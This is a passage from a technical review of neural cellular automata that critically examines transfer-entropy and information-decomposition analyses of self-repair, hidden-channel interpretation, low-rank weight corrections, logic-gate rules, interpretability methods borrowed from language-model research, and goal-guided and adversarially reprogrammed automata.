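Masumori and colleagues also measured which cells help to predict which others. For this they used transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced in 2000 to detect which of two systems drives the other. It measures how much the past of cell X improves a prediction of cell Y's next state, beyond what Y's own past already tells. With a history of one step, the formula is

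TE(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) × log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

where x and y are the present states of the two cells, y′ is Y's next state, and the sum covers every combination of the three.

Suppose X is 0 or 1 at random at each step, and Y always copies X's previous value. Y's present value doesn't help predict its next one, so p(y′ | y) is ½. X's present value determines Y's next value, so p(y′ | y, x) is 1. The log ratio is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 for every combination that occurs, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from Y to X is zero, because Y's value doesn't help predict X's next random value.

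*Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) applied a step-by-step version of the measure to cellular automata with discrete states. According to *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013), such work gave the first quantitative evidence that moving patterns called particles carry most of the information in these automata.

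In the lizard, Masumori and colleagues calculated transfer entropy between each cell and its eight neighbours. They subtracted the incoming values from the outgoing ones and drew an arrow in the net direction. At rest, the arrows mostly pointed away from the fluctuation cores. In the first 20 steps after damage, a ring of high transfer entropy formed around the wound. Arrows pointed towards the wound inside the ring and away from it outside. Similar patterns appeared in automata that grew a butterfly, a fish and a T-Rex.

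The paper describes the arrows near the wound as "corrective inward flow" and those farther away as spreading information about the damage. In the measurements, outer cells near the wound predicted inner cells better than the reverse. This would happen however the hole filled up, because new cells depend on the values of their intact neighbours, whether or not the system compares its current state to a stored representation of the lizard.

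Masumori and colleagues warn that transfer entropy measures prediction and doesn't prove causation. If a signal reaches X one step before it reaches Y by another route, X predicts Y perfectly, although changing X would have no effect on Y. The researchers point out that subtracting the transfer entropy in one direction from that in the other partly cancels such shared influences. In this example it wouldn't, because Y doesn't predict X. The damage is also a shared influence. The researchers wounded each lizard in the same place 100 times and joined the first 20 steps after each wound into one record, so cells that go through similar changes after every wound can predict one another even if they don't interact.

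The one-step history causes another problem. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* recommends very long histories for interpreting the result as information transfer. Masumori and colleagues chose one step because the update rule uses only the present state of the grid. However, the rule uses all 16 channels of the whole neighbourhood, and a single channel's present value omits most of that. Suppose Y repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 and X repeats the same cycle one step ahead. Y's present value does not determine its next value, so X appears to supply 1 bit, even though Y's last two values are enough to predict the next. In this example the false bit appears in both directions and the subtraction removes it, but cells with differently shaped oscillations might leave a false net transfer.

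The estimates are also coarse. The researchers sorted each channel's values into eight bins with equal numbers of values. The formula uses the frequencies of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, but 2,000 steps provide only about four observations for each, so chance alone produces some transfer entropy between unrelated cells. This binning also hides the size of changes, because a cell that fluctuates by 0.0001 fills the bins just as evenly as one that fluctuates by 0.01. The overall pattern of arrows persisted when the researchers used 4 or 16 bins, so the arrows' directions are more reliable than the amounts of transfer entropy.

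### Redundancy and synergy

The word "transfer" can mislead. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) describes two cells in which Y's next value is 1 exactly when X and Y differ now. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, just as in the copying example. But knowing X's current value alone doesn't help predict Y's next value, so the bit can't have come from X alone.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to distinguish these cases. They split the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y into four parts:

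I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information that both sources provide. If both are copies of Y, all the information is redundant. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only the first source or only the second provides. S is synergy, which the sources provide only in combination, for example if Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. James and colleagues show that transfer entropy adds unique information and synergy.

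Masumori and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to pairs of channels within a cell and to the information a cell receives from its surroundings.

| Measurement | At rest | During repair |
|---|---|---|
| Net direction of transfer entropy | Away from fluctuation cores | Towards the wound nearby, away from it farther out |
| How two channels predict their own next values | Synergy largest, unique information about half as large, very little redundancy | All three increase |
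| How a cell's value and the two slopes around it predict its next change | Synergy largest | Redundancy increases, unique information and synergy decrease |

During repair, synergy rises between channels but falls between a cell's inputs, so redundancy doesn't replace synergy throughout the automaton. The change in the inputs was statistically significant across the eight models. Masumori and colleagues suggest that redundancy makes repair more robust because several signals carry the same correction.

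A simpler explanation is that any disturbance large enough to affect all the inputs could make them redundant, even if the rule gained nothing from the duplication. For example, a cell at the edge of a hole has low values and a steep slope on one side, so its values and slopes both indicate the hole.

The result also depends on how one defines redundancy. For each outcome, Williams and Beer's measure takes the smallest amount of information that any source gives about it, even if the sources give different information. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are separate coin tosses and Y records both. Each toss gives 1 bit about every outcome, so the measured redundancy is 1 bit, although the tosses have nothing in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the measure doesn't capture redundancy satisfactorily, and notes that researchers had not agreed on how to measure it. Repeating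 the lizard analysis with other definitions would show whether the shift during repair depends on Williams and Beer's definition.

### Hidden channels in a digit classifier

Transfer entropy and related measures describe how signals relate to each other, but not what they represent. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, investigated what the hidden channels represent in an automaton that classifies handwritten digits. Of its 16 channels, one receives the image, ten give the answer (one for each digit), and five are hidden. The automaton is trained to have every cell give the correct answer.

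Guichard and Nichele measured how much each group of channels varied from place to place. The variation rose quickly and then levelled off in the hidden channels, but stayed close to zero in the answer channels. They interpret this as a division of labour, in which the hidden channels absorb the complexity of the digit's shape and the answer channels reach agreement. The measurement confirms that the two groups hold different kinds of values. But the contrast reveals little about how the automaton works, because the automaton is trained to give uniform answers and any channel that responds to an image will vary across it.

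Guichard and Nichele also compared the hidden channels' maps with each other. Two maps have a cosine similarity of 1 if they have the same pattern, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated in this sense. The average over all pairs was close to zero, which they take as confirmation that each channel has a specialised role. The average can't confirm this, because positive and negative similarities cancel. If three of the five channels had the same map, a fourth had its reverse and the fifth was unrelated to the rest, three pairs would score 1, three would score −1 and four would score 0. The average would be zero even though four channels carried the same information.

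Guichard and Nichele found better evidence in a transfer experiment. They let a trained "teacher" automaton process a digit, then copied its five hidden channels into the first step of a "student" automaton with different weights. The student trained on 1 to 100 examples of each digit and learned to classify all ten digits well from few examples, even when the teacher had trained only on the digits 0 to 5. This is hard to explain if the hidden channels held only templates for those six digits.

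Guichard and Nichele conclude that the channels hold general features, such as edges and intersections. Separate scores for the digits 6 to 9 would show how far the benefit extends to digits the teacher was not trained on. A control that copies hidden channels from an untrained automaton would also help test the conclusion, since even random local filters can turn an image into useful maps.

### Channel maps in MetaLearnNCA

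A month later, Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *MetaLearnNCA*, coupled two automata so that they could learn a new classification task without changing their weights. One automaton classifies images. Besides the image, each of its cells receives 24 fixed numbers, and together these make up a grid that Guichard and Nichele call the "spatial program". The other automaton writes this program. After each attempt on the example images, the surrounding code calculates an error for every cell on a symbol's strokes:

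error = correct label − predicted label

The second automaton uses the errors to rewrite the program, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The program then stays fixed while the first automaton classifies new images. After training on handwritten characters, the system received ten examples of each digit and classified 89.7% of new digits correctly, compared with 79.2% for the best of four other methods.

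Because the weights stay the same, whatever the system learns about the new task must be in the program. Each channel's contribution is much harder to determine. In their two studies, Guichard and Nichele label several channels based on pictures of their values.

| Channel | Authors' label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden channel 12 of the digit classifier | Edges | Maps of one "4" at two sizes |
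| Hidden channel 14 of the digit classifier | Intersections | Maps of one "4" at two sizes |
| Program channel 5 | Attention to a spot | Map from digit classification |
| Program channel 13 | Positive shape matching | Map from digit classification |
| Program channel 21 | Negative shape matching | Map from digit classification |
| Program channel 23 | Compound features | Map from digit classification |

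A picture of a channel's activity can only suggest what the channel does. If channel 14 detects intersections, it should stay inactive when the image contains only lines that don't cross, and silencing it should impair recognition of an 8 more than recognition of a 1.

Guichard and Nichele silenced the program channels one at a time on the handwritten characters. Accuracy fell from 97% by at most about 3 percentage points, so the system depends little on any one of the labelled channels. They attribute this to redundancy in the program, but some channels may hardly matter. Silencing several at once would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should fall sharply if the silenced channels are redundant with one another.

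The labels may not carry over from one program to the next either. The system wrote two programs using the same weights but different examples and random starting values. The programs' values differed by 0.2 on average, but their accuracies were 91.92% and 91.93%.

Stronger evidence shows that the program depends on position. Random noise in one circular patch, covering 6.4% of the grid in all 24 channels, lowered accuracy from 98% to 93.4%, and two patches lowered it to 81.8%. Shifting the images also lowered accuracy. When the system had learned from five examples of each digit, accuracy was 84% after a one-pixel shift and 59% after a four-pixel shift. The program therefore works somewhat like a prepattern.

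### Whether these measurements find a target

Transfer entropy can't detect a setpoint that never changes. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees all week, knowing that constant setting doesn't help predict the heater's next state. The transfer entropy from the dial to the heater is therefore zero, even though the dial determines the temperature. This method would also miss a target stored in the lizard's weights, which don't change after training, or in hidden channels that hold steady. Active information storage, the measure used in Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin's ageing study, has the same limitation.

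The suppression experiment is an intervention, but it tests how well the lizard recovers. The restriction made repair worse without making the cells build anything else. The fluctuations may be part of the process that restores the lizard, but nothing in these results suggests that they describe the lizard.

Stovold and colleagues came closer with their gecko that switches between green and blue. They compressed the state of the whole grid into two numbers and used these to map the possible states. They then reconstructed full states from points across the map, ran the automaton for a few steps from each one and recorded which way the state moved on the map. States near the top moved towards the green gecko and states near the bottom towards the blue one, which helps to explain why a wounded blue gecko healed green. The map shows where the two end states lie and which one the system will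 approach, but it doesn't identify the cells or channels that determine the outcome.

Stovold and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each cell's 17 numbers using a few features from a large dictionary. It used 5 to 8 of its 1,088 features per cell. When they averaged the features over all living cells, the green and blue geckos appeared at opposite ends of the resulting map. But the 17 numbers include the visible colours, so the geckos would separate this way even if no hidden channel recorded which colour to restore.

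MetaLearnNCA is the only system here in which researchers can identify a stored target, because they designed it that way. Its program determines how it labels new images. The system compares its answers with the correct labels only while the surrounding code supplies the error. It has no body shape to restore.

The setpoint test is still necessary for a self-repairing automaton. Researchers can apply it to the weights, which Hartl and colleagues alter, or to the cells' state. An experimenter could start by looking for features that differ between the two geckos and involve only hidden channels, then set those features in a green gecko to the blue gecko's values. If the gecko turned blue, and regrew blue tissue after a wound, those features would hold at least part of the target.

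## Changing weights and circuits to find out what they do

All the cells of an automaton share one set of weights, so changing the weights affects the whole grid at once. Uncoordinated changes usually ruin the picture. If a coordinated change alters one property, such as width, and leaves the rest alone, the rule must allow separate control of that property, but this doesn't show how the cells produce it.

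### Low-rank changes that stretch a grown picture

In September 2026, Hartl and colleagues found such changes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that engineers often use to fine-tune language models. It freezes a layer's original weights W and adds a correction:

W′ = W + β A B

For a layer with m units and n inputs, W has m × n entries. In the simplest case, rank one, A is a column of m numbers, B is a row of n numbers, and the entry of AB in row i and column j is Aᵢ × Bⱼ. A rank-16 correction is the sum of 16 such column-row products. The factor β sets the strength of the correction.

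The update rule in this study has 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights in one layer, 32 × 96 = 3,072 in the other, and 128 constants, for a total of 12,416 parameters. A rank-one correction needs only 96 + 96 = 192 numbers for one layer and 32 + 96 = 128 for the other, which is 320 in all, or 2.6% of the rule's parameter count. For a layer with inputs h, the correction adds A × (B · h) to the layer's result. B combines the inputs into a single number, and A determines how strongly that number affects each unit.

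Hartl and colleagues started with an automaton that grows a blue fish 37 pixels wide and 37 high. They trained one rank-one correction for width and another for height, using 25 combinations of sizes between 25 and 49 pixels:

ΔW = β₀ [ log(dₓ) Aₓ Bₓ + log(d_y) A_y B_y ]

Here dₓ and d_y are the factors by which the width and height should change. At a factor of 1 the logarithm is zero and the weights stay the same. For a width of 49 pixels, log(49/37) = 0.28, and for 25 pixels, log(25/37) = −0.39, so the same correction widens the fish when added and narrows it when subtracted. The two corrections worked when applied together, and they also worked at sizes left out of training.

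They then stretched a different fish, a green lizard and a red fire extinguisher without further training, and largely kept the details inside each picture. This was possible because all these automata shared a base network, which Hartl and colleagues had trained jointly on 120 emojis, each with its own rank-16 correction. To grow a wide lizard, they added the lizard's correction and the width correction to the base. Separately trained automata lack this shared base, so their hidden units may be in different orders. If two hidden units are swapped along with all their weights, the network still computes the same changes, but a correction meant for one unit now reaches the other.

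Finally, they froze the base and trained a separate rank-16 correction for each of about 25,000 emoji pictures. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these corrections varied most. The top two correlated with the pictures' width (r = −0.71) and height (r = −0.73). They found other directions by subtracting the average correction for one group of pictures from the average for another.

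| Direction | How the researchers found it | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and height | Principal components | Stretches or compresses the picture | Changes its brightness |
| OpenMoji style | Average of one emoji collection minus the others | Adds a black outline | Shrinks the picture |
| Fission | Average of pictures with two similar halves minus the others | Splits a picture in two | Some details can disappear when it runs in reverse and fuses the halves |

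### Why control is not yet an explanation

A width correction shows which weights to change to get a wider lizard, but not how the cells determine where the lizard ends. A hidden signal might fade with distance from the centre, with the outline forming where it drops below some level, and the correction might widen the lizard by making the signal fade more slowly. Or the cells might keep extending the body until a local pattern stops them, and the correction might widen the lizard by delaying that pattern.

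The directions from the principal components had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the directly trained width and height corrections, although both kinds change size. Hartl and colleagues take this as a sign that different changes to a rule can control the same feature. Those changes could still act through the same mechanism. Suppose a single direction in the weights controls width, and a principal-component direction and a trained correction each have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it. If the rest of each is unrelated to the other and hardly affects width, their similarity to each other is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.1.

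The method also failed to transfer a harder property, the ability to repair damage. Hartl and colleagues trained a new correction that made one picture better at repairing itself, subtracted that picture's ordinary correction, and added the difference to the automaton for another picture. The resulting automaton was largely dysfunctional. Someone who understood how the repair worked might have known which part of the change to carry over. The ordinary automata had no training in repair, so the stretching experiments don't show whether an injured wide lizard would grow back to its new width.

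### Rules made of logic gates

Another approach is to train a rule that people can read from the start. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, replaced the update rule's neurons with logic gates. Each cell's state is a list of bits, and each gate takes two bits and returns one. There are 16 such gates, including AND, OR and XOR (which returns 1 when its inputs differ). The wiring between gates is fixed, and training sets what each gate does.

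Backpropagation can't adjust a choice between separate gates, so during training the bits become numbers between 0 and 1 and each gate becomes a formula. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each position in the circuit holds a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates. If the mixture is 70% AND and 30% XOR, two inputs of 1 give 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. After training, each position keeps only the gate with the largest weight. Here that is AND, so the output becomes 1.

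As a test, Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit on the Game of Life, using all 512 possible neighbourhoods. It learned the rule perfectly with 336 active gates out of a possible 3,199. The rule itself is short. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. So a circuit can be much longer than the rule it implements, even when each gate is readable.

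A second circuit learned to draw a checkerboard with squares two cells wide on a 16 by 16 grid, starting from random bits. It had 22 active gates, and once the researchers removed those that didn't affect the output, five remained. A simpler rule for a single row shows how so few gates can be enough. Give each cell a colour bit c and a helper bit h, and let it read only its left neighbour:

new c = left neighbour's h
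new h = NOT left neighbour's c

Everything beyond the left edge counts as 0. After one step, the leftmost cell permanently has c = 0 and h = 1. The second cell then settles at c = 1 and h = 1, the third at c = 1 and h = 0, and the fourth at c = 0 and h = 0. The fifth cell matches the first, so the cycle repeats and the colours run 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A row of n cells has settled after n steps, whatever the starting bits. An erased cell recovers one step later, while the error it caused moves right until it passes the far end.

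This rule explains the whole pattern and, like Toom's rule, repairs damage without measuring an error. The learned checkerboard rule behaves similarly in several ways. Its pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. It works on a grid four times as wide when it runs for four times as many steps, and it rebuilds areas that the researchers switch off and on again, although it wasn't trained to do so. Since every run starts from random bits, only the edge of the grid can determine where the squares go. On a grid whose opposite sides connect, the squares could line up with the target at most one time in eight, because there are eight equally likely alignments.

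The comparison fails when some cells stay switched off permanently. In the row, a dead cell would act as a new edge and could shift the colours of every cell to its right. Miotti and colleagues report that the damage stays contained under the learned rule. To explain that, we would have to trace the learned rule's five gates in two dimensions.

Reading the rule explains much less in the Game of Life. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) describes how people have built logic gates, counters and whole computers in the game out of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The rule determines what gliders do, but they aren't part of it, so someone who wants to know why a particular grid adds two numbers has to find the gliders and follow their collisions.

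The lizard probably lies between these cases. Miotti and colleagues' circuit for a 20 by 20 lizard outline uses 128 bits per cell and 577 active gates, compared with 465 gates for a grid of coloured stripes and 22 for the checkerboard. Circuits may grow with the complexity of the pattern, but these three also had different numbers of bits and gates available, and removing unused gates cut the checkerboard's count by more than three quarters. Miotti and colleagues also report unstable training and a need for extensive tuning on harder patterns. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) adds that logic gates make even basic arithmetic awkward.

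*Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) suggests extracting a short equation from an ordinary trained automaton instead and first testing the method on automata that have learned known equations.

### Language-model tools on a shared rule

Researchers who study language models have developed general tools for finding out what a network's parts do. The closest precedent for using these tools on automata is work on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network applies the same small filters at every square of the board, several times before each move. Unlike the lizard, it has three layers, receives the board as input and pools some information across the board's squares.

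A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict in which direction the player would next push a box off each square. A probe that used only the 32 numbers at that square did almost as well as one that used the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, so the network holds its plan for a square at that square. Probes that received the board itself did far worse, which shows that the probe isn't simply computing the plan from the board.

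A shared rule makes probing easier because one probe can serve every cell. It also creates two problems. Neighbouring cells are so similar that thousands of them may amount to only a few independent examples, so the probe needs testing on separate runs. And a probe that sees the whole grid can calculate things that no cell has access to, such as the lizard's area, which it could find by counting living cells.

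Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of the same kind of network. Individual channels hold the plan, so a high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Attempts to change the player's action succeeded 86% of the time when they altered the box channels and 53% when they altered the channels for the player's own movement. Using probes instead, the success rates were 83% and 21%. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

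**Activation patching** copies a value from one run of a network into another and checks whether the output changes to match. In a language model, a patch affects only the layers after it. An automaton updates the same cells again at the next step, so it may erase the patch within a few steps. A failed patch could therefore mean either that the value was irrelevant or that the rule corrected it. Holding the value fixed at every step avoids this problem but disturbs the system permanently. A patch to one cell also changes the slopes that its eight neighbours receive, perhaps to values that never occurred in training. Patching a whole region limits this mismatch to the region's border.

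Because every cell follows the same rule, one sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features can cover every cell and step. But a finished lizard gives it the same 500 or so cell states to train on, over and over. A dictionary as large as the one for the green and blue geckos has more entries than the lizard has cells, so it could end up with a feature for each small patch of the body. Training it on many pictures, sizes and stages of growth would make that less likely. A property of the whole body may also not appear as a feature in any single cell.

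Ablating, or removing, a component of a language model usually affects one place in the network. In an automaton, every cell applies the same rule at every step, so removing one hidden unit from the rule affects about 50,000 calculations in a lizard of 500 cells over 100 steps. If the lizard fails to form, the unit may have mattered for growth, for holding the shape or for both. Removing it only after growth, or only in some cells, would separate these roles.

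Taufeeque and colleagues used a more selective ablation, which erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the difference.

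They also read the weights that connect these channels. Some copy a planned push one square further along its direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and cancel it. The researchers reasoned from this that stronger copying should stabilise longer paths. They multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4, and a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. They used their understanding of the mechanism to choose which weights to change, whereas Hartl and colleagues found their width correction by training and then observed what it did.

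### Why self-repair misleads ablation

Ablation can miss an important part if other parts make up for its loss. Suppose a thermostat controls two heaters. If someone unplugs one, the other runs longer and the room stays warm, which makes the unplugged heater look useless.

Language models do something similar without being trained to. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so trains the network to work with parts missing.

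Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, the components that move information between words:

self-repair = change in the score of the correct word − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. This repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss.

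Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalization, which needs no backup component. Language models divide their activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the remaining activations are scaled up. If the divisor falls by about 2%, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

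Two later studies looked for the parts that compensate when others are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three main attention heads that supply "Mary" lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. To find such backups, the researchers measured the effect of removing each head, both with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect increased. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

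Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups were never switched off. They weakened an important signal by degrees instead of deleting it. In their formula, a unit's contribution to the right answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it points to the wrong answer. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. With the normal signal, the unit contributes 1 − 1 = 0 and looks inactive. When the signal disappears, it contributes 1 and appears to have come to the rescue. But its response to the signal was the same all along. Of the 81 units they tested in four language models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those pushed against the main signal in this way. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the values in between fairly well.

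Ahmad and colleagues tested one task, judging statements true or false, and chose units that visibly promote or suppress words about truth, so their result doesn't rule out other kinds of compensation elsewhere. But their result does mean that a unit that looks dormant in Gong and colleagues' comparison could have been responding all along. It also means that compensation isn't evidence that anything detected a loss, which matters for any argument that infers goals from repair.

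Automata make the problem worse, because damage training directly rewards compensation. The outcome also depends on what the experimenter removes, because the intact rule can restore numbers erased from the cells, while a unit removed from the rule stays gone and only other units can compensate. It helps to measure the effect immediately and again hundreds of steps later, to weaken a component gradually before deleting it, and to remove suspected backups together.

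### Growth during a run and formation during training

An automaton's weights form during training, and its pattern grows during each run. Developmental interpretability is the study of when and why a network acquires its structure during training. The name is confusing here because training corresponds to evolution in biology, while a single run corresponds to the growth of an embryo.

Within a run of the Sokoban network, Bush and colleagues watched plans lengthen and change before each move. Across training, they found that these plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. This fits the idea that the plans provide the benefit, but the two could also have emerged together because both depend on some other ability.

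*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have mostly described what trained networks have learned and paid less attention to how they learn it. Hartl and colleagues' 25,000 corrections, for example, record only the end result of training. An experimenter could save an automaton's weights every hundred rounds of training, grow a lizard from each version and cut off its tail. If a hidden signal appeared well before the lizard could regrow its tail, repair would need something more than that signal. If repair came first, the signal couldn't be necessary for it.

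### Testing whether an automaton represents its target's size

Size is a good property to test because it is easy to measure and no cell can sense the whole body. Hartl and colleagues' width correction offers a quick way to check whether a target size is stored in the weights or in the cells' state. An experimenter could grow a wide lizard, remove the correction and let the automaton keep running. If the lizard shrank back to its original width, the weights would determine the width. If it stayed wide, and grew back to that width after an injury, the cells' state would hold the target width.

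A fuller test needs one rule that can grow a pattern to several sizes, so that the weights can't account for the difference in size. A suitable model is the one that grew a heart whose size depended on one channel of its seed.

1. **Train the automaton.** Train one rule to grow the same heart at widths of 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36 cells, depending on the seed, with a pool and with damage. Repeat this from several random starting weights. Then cut each heart and check that it returns to its own width. If it doesn't, there is no stored width to look for.

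2. **Separate present size from target size.** Trim a heart of width 32 until its visible channels match those of a finished heart of width 24, and leave the hidden channels of the remaining cells alone. If it grows back to 32 while the untouched heart stays at 24, the hidden channels must hold the difference.

3. **Probe single cells.** Train a linear probe to predict the target width from one cell's hidden channels, using trimmed, growing and finished hearts. Test it on new runs, and compare it with probes that receive only the visible channels or the cell's distance from the edge. Many channels may carry nothing about size. In the digit classifier that Guichard and Nichele studied, for instance, the hidden channels that seemed to mark edges and intersections looked much the same for a 4 at full size and at half size.

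4. **Change the stored width.** If the probe predicts the width as v · s + c from a cell's hidden channels s, change every living cell once, by

   s′ = s + α (32 − 24) v / |v|²

This change raises the predicted width by 8α, so a heart of width 24 should grow to 28 when α is 0.5 and to 32 when α is 1. Experimenters should write down these predictions before running the automaton. As a control, they should also make equally large changes in random directions.

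5. **Injure the heart again.** Let the altered heart run for several hundred steps, cut it and see which width it returns to.

6. **Look for backups.** If the heart keeps its old width, train a new probe on the altered states. If the new probe can still find the old width, the cells hold another copy, and the experimenter should change both.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The probe fails, but each heart returns to its own width | The information may be spread over many cells or lie in the shape that remains |
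| The probe works, but changing the stored width has no effect, even after a search for backups | The channels reflect the width without controlling it |
| The heart changes width and then drifts back | The change disturbed the heart but left its target alone |
| The heart loses its shape | The channels matter, but not necessarily for size |
| The heart grows to the predicted width and returns to it after a new injury | The hidden channels represent the target width |

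## Redirecting grown systems, and whether their robustness is desirable

Engineers can give an automaton its target as an input from the start, instead of searching the finished automaton for a stored one. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi, 2022) does this with a small second network, called a goal encoder, that turns the chosen goal into a list of numbers. The program adds these numbers to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. Training adjusts the encoder and the update rule together. It also uses a pool of stored states, so a pattern that grew under one goal often has to continue under another.

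In one experiment the goals were ten emojis, and the automaton learned to turn any of them into any other. In another, the goals were to stay still or to move up, down, left or right. For each move, the training target was a salamander shifted one cell every eight steps. A person steered the trained salamander around a grid with nine times the area of the training grid, and it held together for thousands of steps.

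According to the abstract, the automaton still performs its task "even when only a portion of cells receive goal information". The experiment behind this claim lowered the chance that a cell updates. At 75%, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. Between 25% and 50%, it lost part of its shape and moved only slightly. A cell that skips an update responds to neither the goal nor its neighbours, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing goal information. Withholding the goal from half the cells while all of them kept updating would test the claim directly.

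Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, found the goal-guided design fragile when cells are unreliable. They compared it with an automaton that starts from a learned prepattern, a rough arrangement of colours across the whole grid. They trained both with a 75% chance of each cell updating at each step. As that chance fell towards 25%, the automaton with the prepattern performed almost as well as before, while the goal-guided one soon failed. Montero and colleagues explain that a signal shared by all cells contains no information about each cell's position, so the cells have to pass that information inwards from the edges. Part of the failure may be unfinished growth, because at 25% each cell makes a third as many updates in the same number of steps. Running the automaton for longer would show how much of it is.

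A goal signal can also set a task that was not part of training. In *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026) trained an automaton to mark body parts in CT scans. A "task vector" in every cell specifies which part to mark. A genetic algorithm can add a body part by searching for a new vector using one annotated scan, while the weights stay fixed. The average Dice score (twice the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas) was 84.5% for 15 body parts from training and 60.4% for six new ones.

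The automaton scored highest on new structures that resembled trained ones. It scored 73% on the left lower lobe of the lung, after training on the right lower lobe, and 49% on the stomach. The vector therefore seems to draw mainly on abilities already in the weights. The vector also can't redirect the automaton alone. The automaton receives a starting position for each structure, and without it the average score for new structures fell to 7%.

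### Attackers inside the grid

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tried to redirect automata that, unlike goal-guided ones, weren't built for redirection. They started with an automaton in which the cells of a handwritten digit exchange signals until they all give the same classification of the digit. They froze its rule, gave 10% of the cells a different rule, and trained only that second rule to make all the cells classify the digit as an "8". This took about 2,000 training rounds, roughly a hundredth of what the original automaton had needed. After training, the second rule often worked even when only 1% of the cells used it. When the researchers removed those cells, most digits returned to the correct classification.

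The lizard was much harder to redirect. When attackers made up 10% of its cells, they sometimes removed the tail, but in other runs they only shrank it or made the whole pattern unstable. The same share had no effect when the aim was to turn the lizard red. At 60%, the attackers turned some of the original cells red, but the lizard became very unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each automaton had to learn. When a stroke added at the top turns a 1 into a 7, the cells at the bottom have to change their classification even though nothing around them has changed, so they need to rely on distant signals. A lizard's cells never have to become part of anything else. The researchers suspect that an automaton with several targets would be easier to hijack, and a goal-guided automaton would be a good one to test.

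Their attackers couldn't multiply, a limit that Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues removed in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata* (2022). Two rules share a grid, and each can create only its own kind of cell. Neither can directly kill the other's cells, but both can change the colour and hidden channels that all cells read. The attackers start as a 2 by 2 square, and training penalises them for every original cell that survives. They learned to alter the shared channels so that the original cells died, and then grew into the space. Four cells were enough to turn a green lizard red, remove its tail, or replace a bug with a butterfly.

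Cavuoti and colleagues also used such cells to rescue grow-only automata from decay. The number of cells they needed depended on when and how the pattern decayed. The firework pattern bursts only 80 steps after the new cells arrive, so the researchers had to replace about half of it at the start.

| Automaton | Aim | New cells at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Make every digit an 8 | 10%, often only 1% | Works while they are present |
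| Lizard | Remove the tail | 10% | Varies between runs |
| Lizard | Turn it red | 10% | No effect |
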